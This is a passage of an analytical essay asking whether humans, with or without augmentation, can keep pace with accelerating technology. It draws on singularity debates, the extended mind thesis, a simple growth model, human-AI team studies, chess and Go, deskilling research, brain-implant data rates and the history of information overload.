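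Kurzweil accepts the second half of the dilemma. In *The Six Epochs* he writes that the changes will appear to break the fabric of history, but that this "will be the perspective of unenhanced biological humanity". Asked whether people would still be human after the changes he expected, he answered, "That depends on how you define human", and said he preferred to define humans as the species that seeks to go beyond its limits and succeeds. He also objected when More spoke of "the remaining human future", because he thought the period after the singularity would be "post biological" but still human. So in Kurzweil's terms, only unenhanced humans fail to keep up. The usual paraphrase of his definition, that humans can no longer keep up, omits "unenhanced" and attributes to him a view he denies.

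Kurzweil's restriction to unenhanced humans is easier to defend than it looks. Engineers still rate engines in horsepower, though horses stopped pulling most loads long ago, and "more than an unenhanced human can follow" could likewise remain a useful standard even if no unenhanced humans were left. But the standard has to be fixed, and Kurzweil doesn't specify which tools an unenhanced human may use. In 2005, an unenhanced human had a search engine and a mobile phone. If the term means a person with the ordinary tools of the day, the standard rises every year, and the threshold recedes just as it does when enhanced people count as human. If it means a person with the tools of a particular year, he should name the year, and testing the definition would eventually require finding people willing to work with only those tools.

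Sullivan also wrote that the people at the cutting edge might be unable to follow the singularity, "unless one says that those people are the Singularity". In that case, enhanced people would have become what everyone else could not follow, and the definition would separate two groups of people instead of separating people from machines.

Chislenko thought that much of the resistance to this idea came from attachment to a fixed identity. When something familiar changes beyond recognition, even for the better, it looks much like destruction. He called this "death forward", and advised people to think of themselves as processes. Vinge felt the same difficulty about very long lives. In his 1998 replies, he wrote that he could imagine living for ten thousand years, but that to live for a million or a billion he "would have to become something greater". He didn't object to that, but noted that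 the goal was no longer quite what it had seemed.

Someone who changes greatly by enhancing themselves may not have failed to keep up. A six-year-old can't follow quantum mechanics, but the physicist she becomes can, and nobody would say she failed to keep up with physics. She learned it in steps that each made sense from the one before. Enhancement in small steps might work the same way, even if the person at the beginning could not have understood the person at the end. The comparison fails if the steps are large, or if the part that does the understanding is no longer the person.

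### Is an AI assistant part of the person who uses it?

Both halves of the dilemma assume a clear difference between a person and a person's tools. In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that the skull is the wrong place to draw that line. They begin with someone who must decide whether shapes on a screen will fit into sockets. She could rotate each shape in her head, press a button that rotates it on the screen, or use a future brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. Tetris players already have the first two options. Research that Clark and Chalmers cite found that rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. Players also press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so the rotation is part of their thinking as well as a way of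 moving the piece.

Clark and Chalmers find it natural to count the implant's rotation as thought. The button does the same job as the implant, so its rotation should count too. They argue more generally that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call the same process thinking inside the head. On this view, a definition that treats a person with a brain implant as enhanced and a person with a smartphone as unenhanced needs a reason other than where the device is.

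One possible reason for not counting tools as part of a person's thinking is that real thinking is portable. Clark and Chalmers call this picture the "Naked Mind", a package of abilities that a person can bring to any task, whatever the surroundings. The phrase "unenhanced human" seems to assume something similar. Clark and Chalmers agree that the brain's portable abilities are interesting in themselves, but they argue that what matters is having a resource reliably at hand. An engineer who always wears a slide rule on his belt has it as reliably as he needs, and brains also lose abilities temporarily, during sleep and drunkenness.

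Their best-known example is a man named Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. A woman named Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. They note that Otto rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant, can get at it easily, automatically trusts what it contains, and consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down. They think the first three features are crucial and the fourth is debatable. In 1998 they thought the Internet was likely to fail this test "on multiple counts", except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

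An AI assistant on a phone now passes the first two tests for many people. The third, automatic endorsement, is harder to pass because a language model can be fluent and wrong, so a careful user checks its answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats automatic endorsement as the main way teams of people and AI go wrong, and concludes that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". So the more carefully people use an assistant, the less it counts as part of their minds by this test. The fourth test is even harder to pass for anyone trying to keep up. A person who asks an assistant about a result that appeared this morning can't have already accepted it, whereas a notebook like Otto's holds only what its owner accepted earlier.

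Otto can act on the address in his notebook, "53rd Street", without understanding anything more. If he copied a proof into the notebook, he could look it up whenever he wanted and still might not be able to follow a single line. The extended mind thesis therefore gives stronger support to claims about what people can remember and do than to claims about what they can understand.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject Clark's view that a tool can be part of a person's mind. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with their joke: "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" The answer, on Clark's view, is that it was coupled to the mathematician. They call the step from "this thing is closely connected to a mind" to "this thing is part of a mind" the "coupling-constitution fallacy". The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are closely connected to the muscle but aren't part of it. The joke proves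 little, since no single brain cell thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, but the fallacy is a real risk. A manager in constant touch with a brilliant engineer doesn't thereby understand the engineer's designs, and we would normally say that the company, not the manager, had kept up.

Adams and Aizawa also offer a test for what counts as thinking. They argue that thoughts have meaning of their own, unlike stop signs and written words, which mean what people have agreed that they mean, and that brains process information by different principles from tools. Some of their examples are out of date. They listed using language and recognizing faces among the things that brains could do and consumer electronics could not, and a phone now does both. That doesn't refute them, since a phone might do both differently from a brain. But other defenders of the extended mind no longer rely on a likeness between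 tools and brains. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a "second wave" of them, who hold that a tool may extend thinking by adding something the brain lacks.

Clark has since applied the idea to AI. He answered the pencil joke in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*. In a more recent interview quoted by Downes (2025), he says that outside information "properly integrated" with what the biological core knows counts as part of the extended mind. He expects people to get used to this as they take up more personalized AI. He has also worked with two colleagues to build Digital Andy, a language model that looks up passages in his writings before it answers questions about them. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) take the question usually asked about people and their tools and apply it to the machine. They ask whether Digital Andy is itself an extended system,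 with the store of writings as its notebook.

Clark doesn't think every such extension is good for the person. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he has called for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that ensure handing over thinking adds to people's own abilities and doesn't degrade them. *Doom Researching* itself distinguishes augmentation from substitution. Three researchers might sound equally up to date at a conference while relying on AI to different degrees. One who has an AI find a reference still makes the judgments, one who has it summarize the literature instead of reading it has handed over part of the work, and one who lets it decide which questions matter has handed over most of it.

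The same doubt applies to contributing. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined "midtended" for work that falls between what a person intends and what an outside process adds. If a designer repeatedly accepts and alters an AI's suggestions, it may be impossible to say which of them contributed the design.

A keep-up definition doesn't need a theory of where the mind ends. Clark and Chalmers hold that some intermediate cases have no definite answer. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) discusses what users lose when their AI systems change, and its argument is meant to hold even on the weaker view that AI is only scaffolding for thought. A definition can state which aids it allows, but it would be better to report both what people can follow with the assistant and what the same people can follow without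 it. A growing gap between the two would be worth knowing about, whatever we call the combination of person and assistant.

### A model with two rates

A simple model shows how much augmentation people would need to keep up. Suppose technology produces 1 unit of new material in the first year and its output doubles every year. People can at first absorb 16 units a year. The numbers are invented, so only the comparison between the columns matters.

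| Years from the start | Output | Capacity, if fixed | Capacity, doubling every two years | Capacity, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| 6 | 64 | 16 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 256 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 | 512 | 16,384 |

If people's capacity is fixed, output matches it after four years and then exceeds it. If capacity doubles every two years, this happens after eight years. If capacity doubles every year, output never reaches it, because people always have 16 times the capacity they need.

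More generally, if capacity doubles every *d* years, output catches up when 2^*t* = 16 × 2^(*t*/*d*), which gives *t* = 4*d*/(*d* − 1) for any *d* greater than 1. Slow augmentation barely delays the crossing. Doubling capacity every ten years moves it from 4 years to about 4.4, a delay of roughly five months, while doubling every 15 months moves it to 20 years. Single improvements don't help much either. A drug that doubled everyone's capacity once would delay the crossing by one year, and an implant that multiplied it by a thousand would delay it by about ten.

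So augmentation defeats the definition only if people's capacity keeps growing at least as fast as the thing they are trying to follow. Sullivan was right that the people at the front are advancing too, but they will still fall behind if they advance too slowly. We need measurements of people working with machines, and of brain implants, to find out whether any real form of augmentation comes close to the required rate.

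Kurzweil describes human intelligence as having a biological part that is "essentially fixed in capacity" and a machine part that doubles every year, and he expects the machine part to predominate by the 2030s. If the biological part supplies 15 of the original 16 units in the model and the machine part supplies 1, output and the machine part stay equal as they grow, and the combined person keeps up forever with 15 units to spare. But after ten years the total capacity is 1,039 units, of which the brain supplies 15, or less than 2 percent. The dilemma is again whether a human has kept up or a machine has kept up with a human attached. The result also depends on the machine part's starting size. If it had begun at half a unit, output would have overtaken the combined person in about five years, even though output and the machine part were doubling at the same rate.

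People would have a harder time keeping up under Kurzweil's own account of progress than under this model. He holds that the doubling time is shrinking, and that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by its end. If output kept speeding up like that, it would eventually overtake a capacity that doubled every year.

Kurzweil considered a more extreme case in a discussion with the roboticist Hans Moravec, which he recounts in the exchange with More. If computing power grows in proportion to knowledge, and also determines how fast knowledge accumulates, both grow exponentially. If the resources spent on computing also grow in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge, and the formulas reach infinity at a finite date. No capacity that doubles at a steady rate could keep up with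 that. Kurzweil assumes that growth stops just short of infinity, and he remarks that only a small change in the assumptions separates the "wall" from the "surge".

### What the model leaves out

The two rates are linked, because a tool that helps engineers follow new designs usually helps them produce new designs as well. Kurzweil says his thousand accelerated scientists would first invent technology to make themselves more intelligent, and they would presumably use it to do more science. If an assistant doubles both what a field can read and what it writes, the field is no better at keeping up than before. Augmentation helps people keep up only when it improves reading more than writing.

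According to More, other things would also slow the process down. Software projects in large companies often fail because nobody has reorganized the work around them, and businesses used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became visible in the mid-1990s. He expected different parts of technology and humanity to advance at different rates, "with the slower holding back the faster". Such delays could help people keep up by slowing output, or make it harder by slowing the spread of the tools.

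In the model, every unit is also equally hard. A thousand years of living would give Vinge's dog no human insight, and neither would doubling its reading speed. If people can't understand some future work however fast they read, then units per year is the wrong measure of capacity, and augmentation would have to change what people can grasp as well as how much. But people don't have to absorb everything, because a good summary or a better theory can replace a hundred papers, as Newton's laws replaced many separate rules about falling bodies and planets.

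The most serious problem is that the model assigns one capacity to people as a whole, even though access to the tools would be unequal. Kurzweil's answer is that information technology halves in price every year. In 2005 he estimated that a technology takes about a decade to go from its first, expensive version to a cheap, refined one, and he expected this to fall to five years by 2015 and to two or three by 2025.

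How far late adopters fall behind depends heavily on the length of those delays. In the version of the model where the best tools double capacity every year, suppose that some people always have the tools that the best-equipped had ten years earlier. From year ten on, they can absorb only 1/64 of the output. With a five-year delay they can absorb half, and with a delay of four years or less they never fall behind. Kurzweil's forecast would therefore take late adopters from far behind to keeping up, but only if technology kept to its old pace. If output and the best tools doubled every six months, a delay of two and a half years would leave people as far behind as a five-year delay does when doubling takes a year.

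Price is only one obstacle. In the 1998 discussion, Anders Sandberg argued that the differences between groups will grow if technical change builds on itself and moves faster than knowledge spreads. He also saw forces that could narrow them. Swedes nicknamed the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when few but the rich owned one, but by 1998 so many people had one that it had lost that association. Still, he thought access was becoming less of a problem than the skill to use the technology well, which falling prices don't provide.

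The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expected most of humanity not to take part. A small group might go "beyond view", and the rest would barely be aware of it, though the group would still have to protect itself from their envy. Vinge doubted that such beings would depend for long on the people he called "stay-behinds". In his reply to Sandberg, he supposed that the division might not follow national borders and that something like a third world could be spread through the whole world, "perhaps even city block by city block", with acute social strains. A single date for the singularity would then mean very little, since people on one block might follow developments that their neighbors on the next could not.

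## Do people working with machines keep pace in practice?

Experiments have only indirectly tested whether augmentation raises people's capacity fast enough for them to keep up. Most compare a person using an AI system with the person or the system working alone.

A person who does better with an assistant than without one has gained something. But if keeping up means contributing, the team also has to do better than the machine would alone.

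### Teams that do worse than their AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to people alone and to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

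*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that where a person was better than the AI, a team of the two beat the person by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54. The second case will become more common as AI improves.

People could avoid this loss by leaving a stronger AI's answers alone, but they don't know which ones to leave alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. Experience reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Yet people also tend to discount correct AI advice.

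Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was older software that classified or predicted things. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated it for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, so the average person with AI did better than about 70 percent of people without it. In the 171 comparisons where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the teams trailed the better solo performer by 0.35. This doesn't show a decline from the earlier analysis, where the gap was 0.23, because the margins of error overlap and almost all the experiments are different.

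In one medical trial, physicians with access to a language model scored slightly higher than physicians without it, but lower than the model alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians a set of difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those with only ordinary reference tools. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with ordinary tools. The physicians with GPT-4 had access to its knowledge but used very little of it in their answers.

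These results don't rule out a person improving on a stronger AI. They varied widely between experiments, and teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory. Only about 9 percent of the comparisons included the AI alone, and those experiments may not be typical. Vaccaro and colleagues also included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the systems were already old.

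The 2026 analysis is itself a small example of people trying to keep up. Reviews of this literature go out of date because updating them takes so much labor, so the researchers had AI agents do the work. The agents screened 15,495 records, checked 2,403 papers in more detail and extracted the numbers from the 420 that qualified. The researchers audited a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages and had an AI from a different model family check more. They now have an up-to-date picture of the field but haven't read most of its papers, so whether they are keeping up depends on which aids the definition allows.

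### How long the chess teams lasted

Chess is the longest-running case, because computers passed the best human player in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The next year Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any mixture of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method for working with the programs mattered more than strength at chess.

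Mixed teams seem to have kept some advantage for years after that. Kevin Kelly reported that mixed teams won 53 games in a 2014 tournament and unaided programs won 42, but these totals are weak evidence without the number of games each side played.

The advantage has since disappeared, probably in the second half of the 2010s, though no single match marks its end. As programs improved, people who overrode them were increasingly making a mistake. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move and the main federation allows computers, games now almost always end in draws. This makes it hard to prove that the human adds nothing, because if both sides play almost perfectly, the game will be drawn whatever the human contributes. But a contribution that almost never changes the result is weak evidence that people are keeping up.

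In chess, people went on contributing to human-machine teams for at least eight years after a machine beat the best player, and perhaps for twenty. An average over many experiments can't show this pattern, because it mixes tasks at the stage chess had reached in 1997, tasks at the stage it had reached in 2014, and tasks where the human now only gets in the way. Other work may not follow chess exactly. The rules of chess define winning, but a scientist also has to decide which questions are worth answering, and a human could stay useful to a team in that role for longer.

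### Experts against an AI researcher

Kurzweil's definition would be most affected if humans fell behind in AI research, since his singularity comes from machines that redesign themselves. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts on one part of that research, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them.

The study had eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting data to train a language model. The researcher, whether a person or a model, described an experiment in words, and a separate AI coding agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The researcher then planned the next experiment, and this continued until they had used 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip or 120 hours had passed. Because everyone had the same coding agent, programming skill made little difference.

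Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and kept only the best human attempt on each task. They then compared how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

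The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, against $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. A measure that ignores computing time and counts only the quality of the final result doubled more slowly, about every 15 months.

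The test compared experts with AI and didn't measure what they can do together. The experts had an AI programmer, which no researcher had a few years earlier, but they were "unenhanced" in the skills being tested, because they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The result shows that experts restricted in this way had fallen behind on these tasks, but leaves open whether an expert advising Opus 5.5 would beat Opus 5.5 alone.

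In the transcripts, the strongest experts first measured how much a result varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, so a person who added only that habit might improve the team. But the habit is easy to describe, so the next round of training may remove the person's advantage. At the recent pace, an aid that doubled an expert's efficiency once would offset three months of model progress.

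Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the AI submissions in this test, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either. Of those, 72 percent combined published methods, 20 percent followed an existing recipe, and 8 percent altered a component. Forty hours of computing may be too little for anyone to invent something and show that it works.

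The tasks were also unusually tidy, because the researcher could use a quick and reliable score to check whether an idea had worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and no expert tried the harder version.

People still seem to be better than AI models at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 choices between two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher and 50 percent for guessing. But the test measures agreement with people, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would be marked down for disagreeing with them. Nobody yet knows which of the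 proposals would have succeeded.

### Learning from a stronger player

People who can no longer contribute to a field may still be able to understand it. Board games are a good place to test this because machines have played them at a superhuman level for years, and their moves are all recorded.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract new chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself without seeing any human games. They searched its internal workings for concepts, meaning patterns that influence its choice of moves, and kept only those that another AI could learn and that were absent from human games. They then gave four top grandmasters example positions for each concept, together with part of AlphaZero's analysis. After studying these, all four chose AlphaZero's moves in similar positions more often than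 before.

This is direct but limited evidence against the goldfish comparison. AlphaZero knew things about chess that no person knew, and some people could learn them in a short time. But four grandmasters are too few to show whether they improved by learning AlphaZero's ideas or through practice. The researchers also discarded ideas that another AI failed to learn, which favored ideas that can be taught. The result therefore doesn't show how much superhuman knowledge people could learn.

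The evidence from Go has a larger sample and no such filter. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, used a strong Go program to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also began to make moves that nobody had made before, and those moves were better than earlier new moves had been.

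Players could have improved by memorizing the programs' favorite openings, which would be more like Otto copying a proof into his notebook than understanding it. The rise in new moves suggests that they did more than copy, though a new move can also come from memorizing a computer's reply to an unusual position. The professionals remained far weaker than the programs, even though they were improving faster than at any other time in the record.

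In 2023, however, the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 games out of 15 without computer help during play. He had learned his tactic from the games of a second program, which researchers had trained to search for the first one's weaknesses. The tactic was to surround stones in a way that the stronger program failed to detect. A person can therefore sometimes use one machine to understand another better than its makers did, an ability that chess and Go ratings don't measure.

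### Working without the assistant again

Chess grandmasters and Go professionals study how machines play to get better at playing unaided. Most people use AI to finish a task, and the evidence on what they learn from doing so is less encouraging.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some practiced mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their books. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48 percent, and the hinting version raised them by 127 percent. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had used only books, while those who had used the hinting version scored about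 the same as the books-only group.

Adults learning a professional tool show a similar effect. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Developers who used an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, compared with 67 percent for those who worked without one. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. Developers who asked it for explanations remembered more of what they had done than those who only had it write the code.

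That trial bears closely on the keep-up definition because learning unfamiliar libraries is how working programmers follow technical progress. The developers with the assistant had adapted to the new technology enough to use it, but they understood it less well than their colleagues.

People can also lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In procedures performed without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterward. The study compared two periods and was not a randomized trial, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop.

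A field could seem to keep up for years, judging by its papers and products, while its members became less able to explain them. Testing those members without their assistants could reveal this. But losing a skill doesn't always mean losing understanding. Few engineers today can use a slide rule, yet they understand engineering just as well. The harm depends on whether the machine has taken over a routine step or the work that teaches people the subject.

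### Implants and the ten-bit limit

Brain implants are meant to augment people more directly, and some of their backers present them as a way to keep up with AI. Elon Musk has said that the purpose of his company Neuralink is to let people live in symbiosis with AI, "because we have a bandwidth problem", by which he means that fingers are too slow.

The implants now in use serve people with paralysis and have made real progress in helping them. A speech implant records activity in the brain areas that control speech as the person tries to speak, and a computer turns it into text or a synthetic voice. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026), an article in Chinese, compares the main results. In 2023 a Stanford team reached 62 words a minute with 23.8 percent of the words wrong, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco reached 78 words a minute. In October 2026 Neuralink announced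 75 words a minute with 5.8 percent wrong, from one person with the nerve disease ALS in the first week of use. The company has not said whether 75 was a peak or an average, or whether it had chosen the sentences in advance.

A group at the University of California, Davis has the best evidence of everyday use. Their participant, who also has ALS, used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and produced more than 180,000 sentences. He works full time using the implant, according to *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026).

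Other implants let people move a cursor. Neuralink had 21 participants by January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which also gives the company's estimate that people normally use a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second. (A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.) Antipov's *Рекорд мозга* (2026) reports that a Neuralink participant has since reached 11.32 bits per second. Laboratories use different tasks and formulas, so the comparison with a mouse is unreliable. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured only about 5 to 6 bits per second for the mouse on its test, and less than 0.5 for Brainfingers, a device that needs no surgery.

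Merge Labs, a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, wants to connect to neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. It announced this long-term research program in January 2026 and reported no measured data rate.

All these devices may be approaching a limit set by their users rather than their electrodes. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behavior as a whole runs at about 10 bits per second. They counted how many different actions a person could have chosen in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task. For example, an expert typist produces 120 words a minute, which at 5 characters a word is 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

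Slow fingers don't seem to be the explanation. In blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions, people study a scrambled cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to study it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second, while barely moving. The eye can take in more than a billion bits per second, but nearly all of this has no effect on what the person does.

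The typist's formula also works for speech implants, so they can be compared with natural abilities. The Stanford and Neuralink speech figures in this table are converted from words per minute without adjusting for errors. The other figures, except the cursor record, come from Zheng and Meister.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Handwriting through an implant, 2021 | 1.5 |
| Memorizing binary digits, world record | 4.9 |
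| Speech implant, Stanford, 2023 | 5.2 |
| Speech implant, Neuralink, 2026 | 6.3 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Cursor implant, Neuralink's record, 2026 | 11.3 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, counted by its sounds | 39 |

The speech implants are still slower than a good typist. Their accuracy has improved far more than their speed. Correct words per minute rose by about half between the Stanford and Neuralink results, from roughly 47 to 71, but the patients were different, so this is only a rough indication of the growth rate. The increase is far from a doubling every year, and most of it restores what healthy people can already do.

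Zheng and Meister call the belief that our minds are much faster than our mouths "the Musk illusion". They predict that Elon Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well.

Their estimate of 10 bits per second is rough, since its supporting figures run from about 5 to 50. It also depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites research that puts speech at about 39 bits per second by its sounds and about 13 by its words. This uncertainty matters little to Zheng and Meister, who are trying to explain a hundred-million-fold gap between the senses and behavior, but it matters more to someone planning an implant, for whom a fourfold improvement would be a great success.

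Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist interviewed by The New York Times (2024), objected that they left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics and so has an interest in the matter, tried to put a number on this. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he calculates that describing the positions of 14 groups of joints ten times a second, with ten possible positions each, takes about 465 bits per second. That rate is enough to describe any sequence of these positions. But people don't choose a new position for every joint ten times a second, so the rate at which they control their bodies must be lower.

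Angle argues more convincingly that an implant may need to record a great deal of brain activity to recover a slow stream of decisions, just as a speed camera needs a sharp image to read the few characters on a license plate. This is a good reason to add electrodes, but more electrodes wouldn't make the decisions any faster. Angle agrees that feeding the senses more data would probably not speed up thought, and Sauerbrei found the case for a limit on conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get around the limit.

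The brain might still contain a faster stream of thought that the body cannot express. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, treats this as an open question but doubts that tapping such a stream would help much. A speech implant that reads deeper into the brain will also pick up words that the user is silently reading, considering or suppressing. The user still has to decide which of those words to say, and can't do that any faster than before.

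Even a perfect speech implant would do little to help someone follow technical progress, because it speeds up expression, and following progress depends on what the person takes in and understands. Bits per second are a poor measure of that. Jiang points out that a short sentence can convey a lot to a listener who shares the background, and a specialist can learn more from one line of a paper than a beginner can from the whole of it. At the typist's rate, eight hours come to about 58,000 words. That is enough to follow a field if the words are well chosen, but far too few if the reader must go through everything that machines can write. The augmentation most likely to help is therefore an assistant that selects and explains the material, which brings back the problems of trust and lost skill.

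The evidence on teams, chess and AI research is about whether people can still contribute. They have fallen behind in some tasks and keep up in others for a limited time. The evidence on grandmasters, Go players and programmers is about understanding. It suggests that people can still understand after they can no longer contribute if they study the machine's work, but that their understanding can fade if they merely use it. The colonoscopy results are about people adapting to a tool in a way that makes them dependent on it. None of these studies measured whether augmented people are better at predicting what technology will do next.

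## Did people lose track of technology long ago?

Experiments on people and their AI assistants can suggest that people were keeping up until recently, but some who argued about the singularity in the 1980s and 1990s thought people had stopped keeping up long before.

Alexander Chislenko wrote in 1998 that for most people the point where they can no longer keep up "has already arrived". He argued that published forecasts of population, weather or oil prices might be fairly accurate, but that such figures no longer reflected the progress of civilization. Nobody had a useful model of what drove that progress, he wrote, and most people had never tried to build one. He thought a future with more and smarter machines would look to them about as confusing as the present.

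Damien Sullivan gave a more concrete example that year, in a post to the Extropians list with the subject line "been there, done that". He had heard people say that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet companies built both. He therefore regarded a company as a kind of superintelligence, whose chief executive has an ordinary mind but makes decisions based on more work than any one mind could do. He concluded that the singularity, as far as superhuman achievements went, had already happened or was still going on, and that it was a product of language, money, writing and law.

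One of the singularity scenarios Vinge took seriously was "Metaman", in which people and their machines gradually merge into something like a single organism. He recalled that a man in the audience at a 1982 AI conference said he thought this version had happened centuries ago.

If these people were right, humans lost the ability to keep up with technology before anyone built a computer. Defining the singularity by that loss would put it in the wrong century, because Vinge and Kurzweil were describing a transformation still to come.

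### Too many books

Complaints about falling behind are old. In *Too Much to Know*, the historian Ann Blair (2011) finds that scholars in antiquity and the Middle Ages were already protesting that there were too many books. Her earlier article *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700* (2003) quotes several such complaints. In 1255 Vincent of Beauvais complained of the multitude of books, the shortness of time and "the slipperiness of memory". In 1545 Conrad Gesner, who was trying to catalogue every known book, called on kings and princes to do something about the "confusing and harmful abundance" of books. In 1685 Adrien Baillet feared that the growing mass of books would return Europe to the barbarism that followed the fall of Rome.

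They had some reason to complain. In the late fifteenth century, a typical French royal magistrate owned about 60 books. A hundred years later, Montaigne had about a thousand, which was exceptional, and in the early eighteenth century Montesquieu had more than three thousand. At a book a week, the magistrate could have read his whole library in 14 months, while Montesquieu would have needed 58 years.

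Scholars coped by giving up on reading everything. They made indexes, dictionaries and collections of excerpts, and they read different books in different ways. Gesner explained that his book on animals was for occasional reference and would be tedious to read from beginning to end. One owner of Erasmus's *Adages* found the printed list of headings so jumbled that he wrote his own alphabetical index to it. These were all forms of augmentation. In the seventeenth century, many scholars believed that learning had declined since about 1600 and blamed these shortcuts, an objection also raised in the argument about AI assistants.

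The complaints describe how the work felt, as do reports from programmers and researchers today who feel left behind by AI. The feeling may be accurate, but scholars had it in 1255, 1545 and 1685, so it can't show that something new has happened. Most of the early complaints were also about books in general, and a scholar who despaired of reading all the theologians might have understood every machine in his town.

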